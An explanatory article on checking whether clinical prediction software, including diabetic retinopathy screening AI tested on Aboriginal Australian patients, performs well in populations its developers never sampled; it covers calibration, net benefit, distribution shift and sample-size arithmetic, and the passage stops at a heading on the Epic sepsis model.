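# Checking that an AI system works for a population its developers never sampled

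## What it means to check a system on people it was not built for

Hospitals, prisons and public agencies often use predictive models on people who differ from those the models were built on. For example, a company might offer a clinic in a small, remote community software that estimates each patient's chance of having a certain disease. The company built the software on records from large city hospitals, with few or none from people like the clinic's patients. The clinic has to judge whether the software is good enough for its patients, but it may know the true diagnosis of only a few dozen of them.

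The source population is the people whose data the developers used, and the target population is the people on whom the clinic plans to use the software. Checking whether the software works for the target population involves the same kind of question and the same kind of statistics whether the software is a neural network that reads images or a score that adds up points for age and blood pressure.

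### Internal validation, external validation and transportability

In internal validation, developers measure a model's performance on people from the same population that supplied the development data, for instance by holding some of the data back or by refitting the model on resampled copies of it. External validation measures how well the finished model performs, unchanged, on people who were not in the development data. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) stress in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that the model must be left unchanged. Refitting it to local data first would measure the performance of the refitted version instead of the original.

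An external validation can still be an easy test if the new population closely resembles the original one. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* defines reproducibility as the ability to give valid predictions in a population very similar to the one used for development, and transportability as the ability to do so in populations that are related but different. Machine-learning researchers make a similar distinction between in-distribution and out-of-distribution generalisation. A model built in one city hospital that does well in another across town has shown reproducibility, but the clinic needs transportability to its own patients.

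*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) describes a check called internal-external cross-validation. The developers of a British model for predicting which covid-19 patients would deteriorate had data on 74,944 adults from nine regions. They built the model on eight regions, tested it on the ninth, and repeated this with each region left out in turn. The chance that the model ranked a random patient who got worse above a random patient who did not stayed between 0.75 and 0.77 across the nine tests. This is good evidence about British regions but weak evidence about a community that makes up a small part of every region, because its results have little effect on the regional averages.

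For this reason Collins and colleagues want a model validated separately for each population it is intended for. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, object to calling any model "validated". One of their examples is a model for deaths among hospital patients with covid-19, which researchers tested on 24 cohorts in 16 countries. On average, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted, but the expected range for a new cohort was 23 to 189, so a hospital in another country could have learned very little from the average.

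Many developers never run an external test. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 studies of AI for kidney disease and found that 136 had no clearly identifiable independent test data.

### The measures, on 1,000 people

Suppose the company tests its finished software on 1,000 new patients at a source hospital, 100 of whom have the disease. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The software gives each patient one of three risks, and the hospital sends everyone with a risk of 10% or more for a follow-up test.

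| Predicted risk | Patients | With the disease | Without it | Follow-up test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 750 | 15 | 735 | no |
| 10% | 150 | 15 | 135 | yes |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 30 | yes |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 250 flagged |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, here 85 of 100, or 85%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, here 735 of 900, or 82%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 85 of 250, or 34%. A patient who has been flagged cares most about the positive predictive value.

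All three depend on the cut-off, but the AUC (area under the curve, also called the c-statistic) does not. It is the chance that a random case has a higher predicted risk than a random non-case. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of a case and a non-case. The case has the higher risk in 71,925 of them, and the two tie in 15,150. Counting each tie as half gives 79,500 out of 90,000, an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

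Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and what happens. The simplest check compares the number of cases observed with the number expected, which is the sum of everyone's predicted risk: 750 × 0.02 + 150 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.70 = 100. With 100 cases observed, the observed/expected ratio (O/E) is 1. A ratio below 1 means the software overestimates risk on average. The calibration slope, which measures the spread of the predicted risks, is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the predicted risk. A slope below 1 means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low.

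A check needs both the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) and the calibration slope, because they can disagree. Riley and colleagues tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients and found a nearly perfect O/E of 1.01 but a slope of 0.72. The model overestimated the risk of the patients at greatest risk, which the O/E did not show because it covers all patients together.

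Net benefit puts the hits and the false alarms on one scale. If *t* is the risk at which a clinician would act, and *N* the number of people, then

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Acting at a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine needless follow-up tests for each case found, so each false positive subtracts one ninth of what a true positive adds. The software scores 0.085 − 0.165/9 = 0.067, equivalent to finding 67 cases per 1,000 people with no false positives. Testing nobody scores 0 by definition, and testing everybody scores 0.100 − 0.900/9, which is also 0 here because the disease's prevalence equals the threshold.

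An impressive result can look smaller when a model is compared with testing or treating everyone, a comparison that is easy to forget. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) evaluates ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women awaiting surgery, 434 of whom had cancer. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of the women with cancer and 164 with benign tumours, for a net benefit of 0.44. Giving all 894 women advanced surgery would have had a net benefit of 0.43. The difference is equivalent to finding about 14 more cancers per 1,000 women with no more false positives.

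### The same ranking with the wrong risks

The clinic now tries the same software on 1,000 of its own patients. The disease looks the same there, so cases are split among the three risk groups in the same proportions as before, and so are non-cases. The only difference is that 4% of patients have the disease instead of 10%.

| Predicted risk | Patients | With the disease | Without it | Observed risk |
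|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 790 | 6 | 784 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 150 | 6 | 144 | 4% |
| 70% | 60 | 28 | 32 | 47% |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 960 | 4% |

Sensitivity is still 85%, specificity 82% and the AUC 0.88. A report that gave only these figures would miss that the software overestimates risk in the new population. It predicts 73 cases and the clinic has 40, an observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of 0.55. Positive predictive value has fallen from 34% to 16%. The clinic tests patients in the middle group because the software puts their risk at 10%, but their true risk is 4%, well under the threshold for acting. Net benefit is 0.014. It would be 0.024 if the clinic corrected the risks first and tested only the top group.

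The AUC misses all this because it depends only on the order of the risks. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, even though every woman with cancer would then be given a risk of 1% or less. A real model's predictions can also become less accurate while its AUC holds steady. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted 5.6% mortality, and the actual figure was 4.1%. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and the actual figure was 2.8%. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline.

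Lost calibration can also matter more than a small difference in AUC. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a study that compared two British scores for heart disease on two million patients. The AUCs were 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual 20% cut-off, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

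A clinic can't always work out the error from local disease rates alone. The same paper describes a model for blocked coronary arteries that was built on patients of whom 31% had the condition, then tested in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The higher local rate suggests that the model would predict too little disease, but it predicted too much.

### Three ways a new population can differ

Covariate shift means that the mix of people's characteristics changes while the risk for any given set of characteristics stays the same. For example, the clinic's patients might be older than the source hospital's, while a 70-year-old's risk is the same in both places. Label shift, also called prevalence shift, means that the outcome becomes more or less common while the mix of characteristics stays the same among cases and among non-cases, as in the clinic's table. Concept shift means that the link between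 characteristics and outcome changes, so the same blood pressure or shadow on an image carries a different risk.

| Shift | What changes | What stays | Effect on the model | Visible without local outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | how common each X is | risk of Y given X | AUC moves; calibration holds if it was good for every kind of patient | yes, by comparing characteristics |
| Label | how common Y is | X given Y | AUC, sensitivity and specificity hold; calibration fails | only by assuming that nothing else changed |
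| Concept | risk of Y given X | nothing that can be relied on | anything can fail | no |

The "effect" column for covariate and label shift comes from a proof in van Amsterdam's *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024). Van Amsterdam expects covariate shift in prognosis, where characteristics such as age cause the later outcome, so populations tend to differ in those characteristics and the AUC changes. In diagnosis, the disease causes the findings, so populations tend to differ in how common the disease is. This is label shift, and it worsens calibration. Published validations of heart disease models are consistent with this, since the change in AUC between the original study and later ones varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. However, the diagnostic figure is based on 16 validations of 11 models, and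 the data did not cover calibration. Pure shifts are also rare. Under pure label shift, a test's sensitivity would stay the same as prevalence changed, but reviews find that it varies, probably because places with more disease also see more advanced disease.

A fall in AUC under covariate shift need not mean that the model has got worse. The new patients may be more alike, which makes them harder to rank. When researchers tested 104 cardiovascular models on new data, the median AUC dropped from 0.76 to 0.64. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised it to 0.68. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues attribute about a third of the drop to the new patients being more alike.

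Concept shift often comes from the way people collect data. One neural network detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were matched on age, pain and similar traits, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched on factors like the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The network seems to have learned a good deal about which patients went to which machine, so it would probably be of little use in a clinic with a single scanner.

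Before it has any diagnoses of its own, the clinic can compare its patients' ages and blood pressures directly with those in the source data. It can also use the software's output, which flags 210 of its 1,000 patients. If only prevalence has changed, the software flags 85% of cases and 18.3% of non-cases, and the one prevalence that produces 210 flags is (0.210 − 0.183)/(0.85 − 0.183), or 4%, which is about 40 cases. Black box shift estimation, one of the methods in *MLHOps* (2023), works on this principle. If patient characteristics have shifted instead and the predicted risks are right, the same 210 flags go with 73 cases, and sensitivity is 78%. The clinic cannot tell from unlabelled data which of these has happened. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that, without an assumption about the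 kind of shift, no method can estimate accuracy in a new population from source data and unlabelled local data. Under concept shift, the software can fail even when the characteristics and the disease rate both match the source exactly.

### Why events govern precision

So the clinic needs local outcomes, and the next question is how many. A measured sensitivity is a proportion from a sample, and another sample would give another figure. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true values compatible with the data, from a method whose ranges contain the truth about 95 times in 100. For a proportion *p* seen in *n* people, the Wilson interval is

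$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

Among 1,000 patients, the clinic's software found 34 of the 40 cases, a sensitivity of 85% with an interval from 71% to 93%. It correctly cleared 784 of the 960 patients without the disease, a specificity of 82% with an interval from 79% to 84%. The sensitivity interval is 22 points wide and the specificity interval only 5, because sensitivity is calculated from the 40 people with the disease and specificity from the 960 without it. Halving the width of the sensitivity interval takes about four times as many cases, which at 4% prevalence means about 4,000 patients.

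If the clinic had tested only 100 patients, it would have had about four cases. Finding all four would give a sensitivity of 100%, with a Wilson interval from 51% to 100%, or from 40% to 100% by the more cautious exact method. The O/E ratio would also be imprecise, because the standard error of its logarithm is roughly one over the square root of the number of events. With 40 cases, the clinic's ratio of 0.55 has an interval of about 0.40 to 0.75, which clearly shows overestimation. With four cases, the interval runs from 0.2 to 1.5, so the clinic cannot tell whether the software overestimates or underestimates.

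Specificity is measured only on people without the outcome, so it is hard to estimate when nearly everyone has the outcome. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports results for one model at three sites, with cancer in 36 of 78 cases at Duke, 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a third collection. Any specificity estimate from the third collection would be based on the two cases without cancer.

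The usual rule of thumb is that a validation sample needs at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller outcome group. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues cite 200 people with the event and 200 without it as the minimum for a full calibration curve. Formulas can now replace these rules by calculating the sample size needed for a stated precision. At the clinic's prevalence of 4%, finding 100 to 200 cases would take 2,500 to 5,000 patients, which may be more than live in the community.

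### What the local evidence can look like

If a clinic has enough cases labelled by a trustworthy reference standard, such as a biopsy or an expert panel, it can measure everything in the tables above and correct the calibration if necessary.

A hospital often has only a few local cases on which to check a system. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* describes a prostate cancer model that researchers applied unchanged at two further hospitals. Its AUC was 0.83 in 91 men at one hospital, with an interval from 0.73 to 0.92, and 0.88 in 29 men at the other, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.00. The second estimate is higher but less informative, because its interval is consistent with both a mediocre model and a flawless one. Testing a skin cancer device on twelve melanomas in darker skin leaves the same kind of uncertainty.

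Some methods return no usable answer when labels are this scarce. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study software that gives each patient a list of plausible diagnoses, which must include the true one at a promised rate for every disease. They show that even unlimited unlabelled local data cannot in general set the lists properly, and they use a labelled local sample instead. If that sample is too small for some diagnosis, their procedure puts the diagnosis on every patient's list, which meets the promised rate but makes its presence there uninformative. With two possible diagnoses, a promised rate of 90% and 95% confidence, their formula requires 42 labelled people with each diagnosis, so the clinic's 40 cases would fall just short.

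In other places the labels exist, but a machine assigned most of them, as when a few experts and many machines grade a language model used in Kenyan clinics. There can then be many graded cases but few whose grades should be trusted. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a way to use both kinds of grade. The analyst computes an estimate from the machine grades for all the cases, uses the cases with human labels to measure how far off the machine grades are, then corrects the estimate and widens its interval to match.

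Some places have no recorded outcomes at all. If nobody has recorded cancers in a population, any conclusion about a lung cancer model's accuracy there depends on an assumption about the kind of shift between that population and the one the model was built on.

### Deciding beforehand what is acceptable

None of these measures has a set pass mark. Collins and colleagues concede that how bad calibration must be to count as poor is subjective. Someone therefore has to choose a limit before seeing the local results, or they will be tempted to pick one that the results meet. Some popular limits are poor choices. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues find no scientific basis for calling a model valid because its AUC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, or because the interval around its new AUC includes the old one.

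Van Calster, Collins and colleagues also reject setting a minimum sensitivity, though many people would ask for one. Depending on specificity and prevalence, "at least 90%" can lead to very different cut-offs, some with far more false alarms than anyone would accept. They would have clinicians decide, on medical grounds, the risk at which they would act, and then compare net benefit at that risk. This seems right for the decision itself. A clinic that still wants a minimum sensitivity, because its patients most fear missed cases, should also state how many false alarms it will accept for each case found.

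A clinic also needs to compare the software's net benefit with that of an alternative, which may be current care, another tool or no testing. Suppose a nurse at the clinic, working without software, picks out 25 of the 40 cases with 60 false alarms. At the 10% threshold, the nurse's net benefit is 0.018, which is higher than that of the software as delivered (0.014) but lower than that of the software with corrected risks (0.024). Both versions of the software have a higher net benefit than no testing. The same local data can therefore support buying the software, refusing it or asking for a recalibrated version, depending on what the clinic does now.

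The whole interval should meet the limit. If the clinic requires a sensitivity of at least 75%, it can't tell whether the software meets that requirement, because the interval around the measured 85% starts at 71%. Had the software found 136 of 160 cases, also 85%, the interval would start at 79% and the clinic could accept its sensitivity.

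## Retinal screening in Aboriginal health services

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is one of the leading causes of blindness in Australia, but treatment prevents most of the vision loss if regular retinal photographs catch it early. Almost half of Indigenous Australians miss the recommended checks, partly because few eye specialists work near them. Software that grades the photographs on the spot could help if it works on people who contributed little to its training data.

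Chia, Hersch and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of a deep learning system for the detection of diabetic retinopathy*, tested Google's ARDA system on Aboriginal patients with diabetes at one community-controlled health service in Perth. They used 1,682 photographs, one per eye, of 864 people who attended between 2013 and 2020. Google had trained the network on 2.3 million photographs. For each finding, the network produces a number between 0 and 1, and a cut-off turns it into a grade. The team fixed the cut-offs before the study began, so the results describe the system as delivered.

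The reference standard was the grade agreed on by three retina specialists. Each graded every photograph alone. When they disagreed about a photograph, they took turns reviewing it and reading one another's comments until they agreed. The two main outcomes are based on a five-step international scale that runs from no retinopathy to proliferative retinopathy, the stage at which fragile new blood vessels grow. "More-than-mild" disease means at least the moderate step, or signs of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. "Vision-threatening" disease means at least the severe step, or macular oedema.

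### Why 183 diseased eyes, and why 1,440 in all

Chia and colleagues expected the system to find 95% of eyes with vision-threatening disease. They decided in advance that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for this sensitivity should be at least 90%, and they wanted a power of 80%, the chance of meeting that requirement if the true sensitivity was 95%.

Suppose the sample contains *n* diseased eyes. The lower end of the interval clears 90% only if the observed sensitivity is at least

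$$0.90 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times 0.10}{n}}$$

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of the usual 1.96 because only one end of the interval matters. If the true sensitivity is 95%, about half of all studies will observe less than that, so a study whose pass mark was exactly 95% would fail half the time. Four studies in five will observe at least

$$0.95 - 0.84\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times 0.05}{n}}$$

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *n* gives

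$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.90\times0.10}+0.84\sqrt{0.95\times0.05}}{0.95-0.90}\right)^2\approx 183$$

which is the number in the paper. With 183 diseased eyes, the system passes if it misses no more than 11. A two-sided interval, the kind the paper goes on to report, needs 1.96 in the formula and about 238 eyes, so 183 is on the lenient side.

If 15% of eyes have vision-threatening disease, a sample of 1,220 eyes will include 183 with it. If 15% of photographs are too poor to grade, the study needs 1,220/0.85, or about 1,435, which Chia and colleagues give as 1,440. They took the 15% prevalence from an earlier Australian study. The Perth archive supplied 217 eyes with vision-threatening disease, slightly more than planned.

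The required sample size depends mainly on the gap between the expected sensitivity and the floor. Raising the floor from 90% to 92.5% halves the gap and increases the requirement from 183 diseased eyes to about 608, which means collecting nearly 4,800 photographs. The same formula works for specificity, but it counts people without the disease, and studies rarely have too few of those. Calibration needs different formulas, and it matters more for hospital risk models than for software that only sorts people into grades.

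### Results against one specialist

For comparison, one retina specialist from a pool of seven graded each photograph without seeing the panel's or the system's grades.

| Outcome | Sensitivity, system | Sensitivity, specialist | Specificity, system | Specificity, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More-than-mild disease | 98.0% | 87.1% | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Vision-threatening disease | 96.2% | 84.4% | 95.8% | 97.8% |
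| More-than-mild disease or ungradable | 93.7% | 74.4% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The interval around the system's 96.2% runs from 93.4% to 98.6%, entirely above the 90% minimum. On the first two outcomes, the system's sensitivity was 11 or 12 percentage points higher than the specialist's, and its specificity was about two points lower.

The system and the specialist graded the same eyes, so only the eyes on which they disagreed can show which was better. The system missed eight eyes with vision-threatening disease. The specialist missed about 34, including seven of those eight. So the system alone caught roughly 27 diseased eyes, and the specialist alone caught one. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be below 0.001 (McNemar's test).

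The errors look fairly mild. In seven of the eight missed eyes, the system still reported more-than-mild disease, so the patient would have been referred, but less urgently. The system also graded ten eyes as proliferative that the panel graded as free of retinopathy. Nine of those eyes had another condition that needed a referral, such as a blocked retinal vein.

However, the specialist saw only a single photograph and no clinical notes, so the result shows that the system outperformed a specialist reading a photograph, but is little evidence of how it compares with a specialist examining a patient. The panel had the same photographs, which matters most for macular oedema, because the better test for it is optical coherence tomography, a scan that shows the swelling in cross-section. The panel instead looked for hard exudates, yellowish deposits, near the centre of the retina. Only 93 gradable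 eyes had severe or proliferative retinopathy, so at least 124 of the 217 "vision-threatening" eyes counted because of macular oedema alone. For more than half of its cases, the headline sensitivity therefore measures agreement with the panel about hard exudates, a proxy for the disease.

### Photographs nobody could grade

The main analysis of more-than-mild disease covers 1,361 of the 1,682 eyes, and the analysis of vision-threatening disease covers 1,348. Each analysis leaves out around a fifth of the eyes because the system, the specialist or the panel could not grade the photograph.

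A clinic can't drop patients whose retinal photographs are unusable, because they still need a referral or another visit. These patients are also unlikely to be typical. In the earlier Australian study, *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Scheetz, Koca and colleagues (2021) excluded 33 of 236 participants for lack of a usable photograph, mostly because of small pupils or cataracts. Those excluded had a median age of 65 and had lived with diabetes for a median of 20 years, compared with 56 and 13 years for the other participants. Long-standing diabetes makes retinopathy more likely, so excluding these patients tends to remove the eyes that a screening programme most needs to examine.

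The last row of the Perth table deals with this by treating an ungradable photograph as a reason to refer. The system's sensitivity falls from 98.0% to 93.7%, and its false alarms rise from 4.9% to 8.3% of eyes that needed no referral. A clinic should plan around these figures, but they have a weakness, since 53% of the system's errors on this outcome were disagreements about whether a photograph was gradable. Specialists disagree about that too. Chia and colleagues looked at earlier comparisons between three-person panels and found that, on average, one panel identified only 44% of the photographs that another had called ungradable.

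Scheetz and colleagues tested how much missing reference grades could have changed their results. Their main analysis gave a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 87.7%. Sensitivity fell to 85.9% when they assumed that everyone without a usable reference grade had the disease, and specificity fell to 76.1% when they assumed that none of them did. The true sensitivity and specificity lie within these bounds, so if the lower bounds are acceptable, the missing grades don't matter. The researchers had also decided before the study to count any photograph the software could not grade as a positive result, which prevented anyone from choosing a more flattering rule later.

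The rule for handling ungradable images also changes published figures elsewhere. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* describes a test of four commercial systems on one set of photographs. Every system's sensitivity rose once the researchers removed the images that human graders had found ungradable.

### Who marked the photographs, and who paid

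All the specialists in the Perth study, both on the panel and in the comparison pool, had trained and certified in the United States. They used an international scale, so "moderate" should mean the same thing in Perth as in Boston. But Scheetz and colleagues suggest that differences in retinal pigmentation may affect how well software works. If graders who rarely see Aboriginal patients misread some normal feature of their eyes, and the system had learned the same misreading from its training labels, the two would agree. The study would then count the error as a success, because nobody examined the patients to check the grades.

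Google paid for the study and took part in its design, data collection, analysis and writing. Four of the seven authors were Google employees who owned shares in its parent company, and the data are not public. Fixing the cut-offs and the minimum performance in advance ruled out two of the easiest ways to make a product look better than it is, but left others open, including the choice of which eyes to exclude and which outcome to put first. A second study, with local graders and no company involvement in the analysis, was therefore more useful than data on another thousand eyes from the same team.

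### Three systems on the same 94 people

*A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Drinkwater, Li and colleagues, 2025) came close to that. Between February and August 2024, a mobile clinic run by Lions Outback Vision, an eye service in Western Australia, visited six communities in the Pilbara, a remote region in the north of the state. It photographed both eyes of 94 people with diabetes, 70% of them First Nations Australians. Two ophthalmologists from the service graded the 188 photographs independently, and a retinal specialist settled their disagreements. A state research fund backed by two mining companies paid for the work. The software suppliers provided their systems free and had no part in the analysis. The study was only partly independent, because three of its authors had also worked on the Perth study.

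The team ran ARDA alongside two systems that already had Australian regulatory approval, Thirona's RetCAD and EyRIS's SELENA+, and adjusted none of the three. Nobody had validated either approved system specifically on First Nations people. ARDA had such a validation but no Australian approval.

Their sample size calculation was simpler than the one in Perth. They wanted to estimate sensitivity to within 10 percentage points, and they expected it to be 90%, with referable disease (moderate retinopathy or worse) in 20% of eyes. That precision requires 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.10², or about 35 diseased eyes, and so 173 eyes in all. The calculation determines how precise the estimate will be but doesn't set a minimum sensitivity for the system.

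The ophthalmologists found referable disease in 39 eyes and none in 135, and could not grade the other 14. The table gives each system's results on the eyes that both it and the ophthalmologists could grade, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| System | Referable eyes found | Sensitivity | Specificity | Ungradable, of 188 | Specificity if ungradable eyes are referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARDA | 39 of 39 | 100% (91–100) | 94.8% (90–97) | 4 | 94.8% |
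| RetCAD | 37 of 38 | 97.4% (87–100) | 97.0% (93–99) | 9 | 96.3% |
| SELENA+ | 33 of 36 | 91.7% (78–97) | 80.8% (73–87) | 24 | 74.8% |

SELENA+, ARDA and RetCAD were tested on the same eyes, with the same camera and the same reference answers, so differences in the patients can't explain why their specificity ranged from 81% to 97%. A clinic relying on published studies would have expected a higher specificity from SELENA+, which scored 91.6% in its original validation. In the Pilbara, SELENA+ also gave no grade for 13 photographs that the ophthalmologists could read. If those count as referrals, it refers 34 of the 135 eyes without referable disease, compared with 7 for ARDA and 5 for RetCAD. For someone in a remote community, a false alarm can mean a long journey to see a specialist.

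Drinkwater and colleagues suggest ethnic bias as a possible reason, because SELENA+ was trained largely on data from Chinese patients. The breakdown in their preprint doesn't support this explanation for First Nations people in particular. SELENA+ cleared 69 of 77 healthy eyes (90%) among First Nations participants, but only 32 of 48 (67%) among other Australians.

SELENA+ differed significantly from the other two systems (adjusted p ≤ 0.002 for each), but ARDA and RetCAD did not differ significantly from each other. ARDA misclassified seven photographs and RetCAD five. Counted by person, the two had the same sensitivity, and RetCAD had the higher specificity. In April 2026 Medicus, the magazine of the Australian Medical Association in Western Australia, nonetheless called ARDA the "clear winner" of the three. Drinkwater and colleagues make a reasonable case for choosing ARDA, arguing that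 sensitivity deserves extra weight because people who rarely get screened may lose sight before the next chance to catch a missed case. But that argument is about how much sensitivity should count, and RetCAD's one missed eye is too little evidence to rank ARDA above it.

Lions Outback Vision now supplies ARDA through a spin-off, Ninox Vision, to clinics in Perth, Albany, the Kimberley and Darwin. According to the Lions Eye Institute's *AI-powered retinal screening tool draws state and national media attention*, the Pilbara project raised screening uptake 17-fold, and the spin-off has since become a charity that provides the AI diagnoses free. Many of these patients would not have been screened without the software, and any of the three systems compares more favourably with no screening than with a specialist.

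Ranking systems that perform similarly takes a larger study. Glance's *Study demonstrates accuracy of new platform for comparing AI-based DR screening systems* (2026) reports a comparison of eight systems on 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. No remote Australian region could supply that many visits, and London's patients cannot represent the Pilbara's.

### Thirty-nine eyes or twenty-three people

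ARDA's 100% sensitivity comes with an interval from 91% to 100%. The lower end follows directly from the Wilson formula. When the system finds every case, *p* is 1, the term under the square root shrinks to *z*²/4*n*², and the lower limit becomes

$$\frac{1+\frac{z^2}{2n}-\frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}=\frac{n}{n+z^2}=\frac{n}{n+3.84}$$

With 39 eyes this is 39/42.84, or 91%. By the same formula, a system must find 35 cases without a miss to support a lower limit of 90%, and 73 to support one of 95%. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* tested another system on 1,051 patients and also found a sensitivity of 100% for referable disease. Only 25 of the patients had referable disease, so the lower limit was 86%, lower than ARDA's although the study included eleven times as many people.

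The formula assumes that the 39 eyes are independent, but they belong to 23 people, of whom 16 had referable disease in both eyes and 7 in one. A person's two eyes have the same age and pigmentation, often both have cataracts, and are photographed by the same person on the same day. If the system reads one eye correctly, it will probably read the other correctly too, so the second eye adds less information than the first.

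The design effect measures the loss. If each person contributes *m* eyes on average, and ρ is the correlation between the system's success on one eye and its success on the other, then

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad \text{effective sample size}=\frac{n}{\text{design effect}}$$

Here *m* is 39/23, or 1.7. With no correlation, the design effect is 1 and all 39 eyes count. With perfect correlation, it is 1.7 and the 39 eyes count as only 23, which gives a lower limit of 23/26.84, or 86%. A correlation of 0.5 gives an effective sample of 29 and a lower limit of 88%. The correlation can't be estimated from the Pilbara results, because ARDA made no mistakes on the diseased eyes. Counting people rather than eyes is the cautious choice, and it matches how a clinic makes referrals.

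ARDA would meet the 90% floor from the Perth study if results are counted by eye (39 eyes), but not if they are counted by person (23 people).

The Perth study treated eyes as independent in both its sample size calculation and its intervals. If diseased eyes paired up as they did in the Pilbara, a correlation of 0.5 between paired eyes would give a design effect of 1.35. Planning for that would have raised the target from 183 diseased eyes to 247, more than the archive held. The result would still hold in the worst case, where every diseased eye came in a pair and the system was always right or always wrong on both. The 217 diseased eyes would then be equivalent to about 108 independent ones, and the interval around 96.2% would start at about 91%, still above the floor.

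Only two of the Pilbara's 39 referable eyes belonged to people who were not First Nations. All three systems caught both, a sensitivity of 100% with an interval from 34% to 100%. Unusually for a minority group, First Nations people have the more precise estimate, because the researchers went to where they live.

The ungradable photographs add uncertainty that the confidence intervals don't include. ARDA graded 10 of the 14 eyes that the ophthalmologists could not read. If all 10 had referable disease and ARDA missed it in each, its sensitivity would be 43 of 53, or 81%. That is an extreme assumption, but the results don't rule it out.

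### Other systems, including one that did worse

Tests on First Nations Australians go back more than a decade, with uneven methods and results. *Automated Multi-Lesion Detection for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy in Indigenous Health Care* describes an early program trained on 1,014 images from an eye hospital in São Paulo and tested on photographs from an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health centre in Inala. Its developers wrote that it needed no training images from the population it would serve. It found every case of bright lesions but only 67% of red ones, such as small bleeds. Quinn, Brazionis and colleagues (2021), in *Facilitating diabetic retinopathy screening using automated retinal image analysis in underresourced settings*, tested another program on 410 Indigenous adults from three remote services in the Northern Territory. Its sensitivity and specificity were both above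 90% for detecting any retinopathy and for detecting proliferative retinopathy. Screening programmes refer people from the moderate stage, which lies between those two thresholds, so these results don't show how accurately the program identifies people who need referral.

The system that Scheetz and colleagues tested, now called Optain, was less accurate at three clinics of an Aboriginal health service in Perth than at two diabetes clinics in Melbourne. Its developers had trained it on more than 200,000 images, all from Chinese adults. Specificity was 70% in Perth and 91.5% in Melbourne, and the AUC was 0.83 in Perth and 0.96 in Melbourne. Sensitivity remained high in Perth, where the software detected 20 of 21 people with referable disease. The Perth specificity was calculated from only 30 people without referable disease, 21 of whom the software cleared. Its confidence interval is therefore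 wide, from about 52% to 83%, but still wholly below the Melbourne figure.

The cameras differed as well as the patients, so the lower specificity in Perth does not show that the software fails on Aboriginal eyes. One of the three Perth clinics used a Topcon Maestro, which no other site had. Specificity was 8 of 15 on that camera and 13 of 15 (87%) at the other two Perth clinics, which is close to Melbourne's, so nearly all of the shortfall came from one clinic. Scheetz and colleagues doubt that the camera was the cause, because an earlier test had also found a slightly lower AUC on Indigenous patients photographed with a different model. They suggest poorer images from older patients with other eye diseases, which would fit, since the clinic with the Topcon was a walk-in ophthalmology clinic. ARDA, however, did not have this problem with Maestro photographs from Aboriginal patients in Perth,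 probably at the same health service. The camera, the clinic's patients and the software's training data all remain plausible causes, and a sample of 15 people is too small to separate them. Photographing the same patients on two cameras would at least show whether the camera was responsible.

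## Hospital risk models and the number of patients a local check needs

Retinal screening software sorts people into grades, but many hospital models estimate each patient's risk, such as a 20% chance of needing intensive care. Checking those estimates usually takes more patients than checking grades, and many hospitals have relied on the seller's figures instead of running their own check. Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many US hospitals, sells a sepsis model that did much worse in an outside test than in the company's own.

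### The Epic sepsis model

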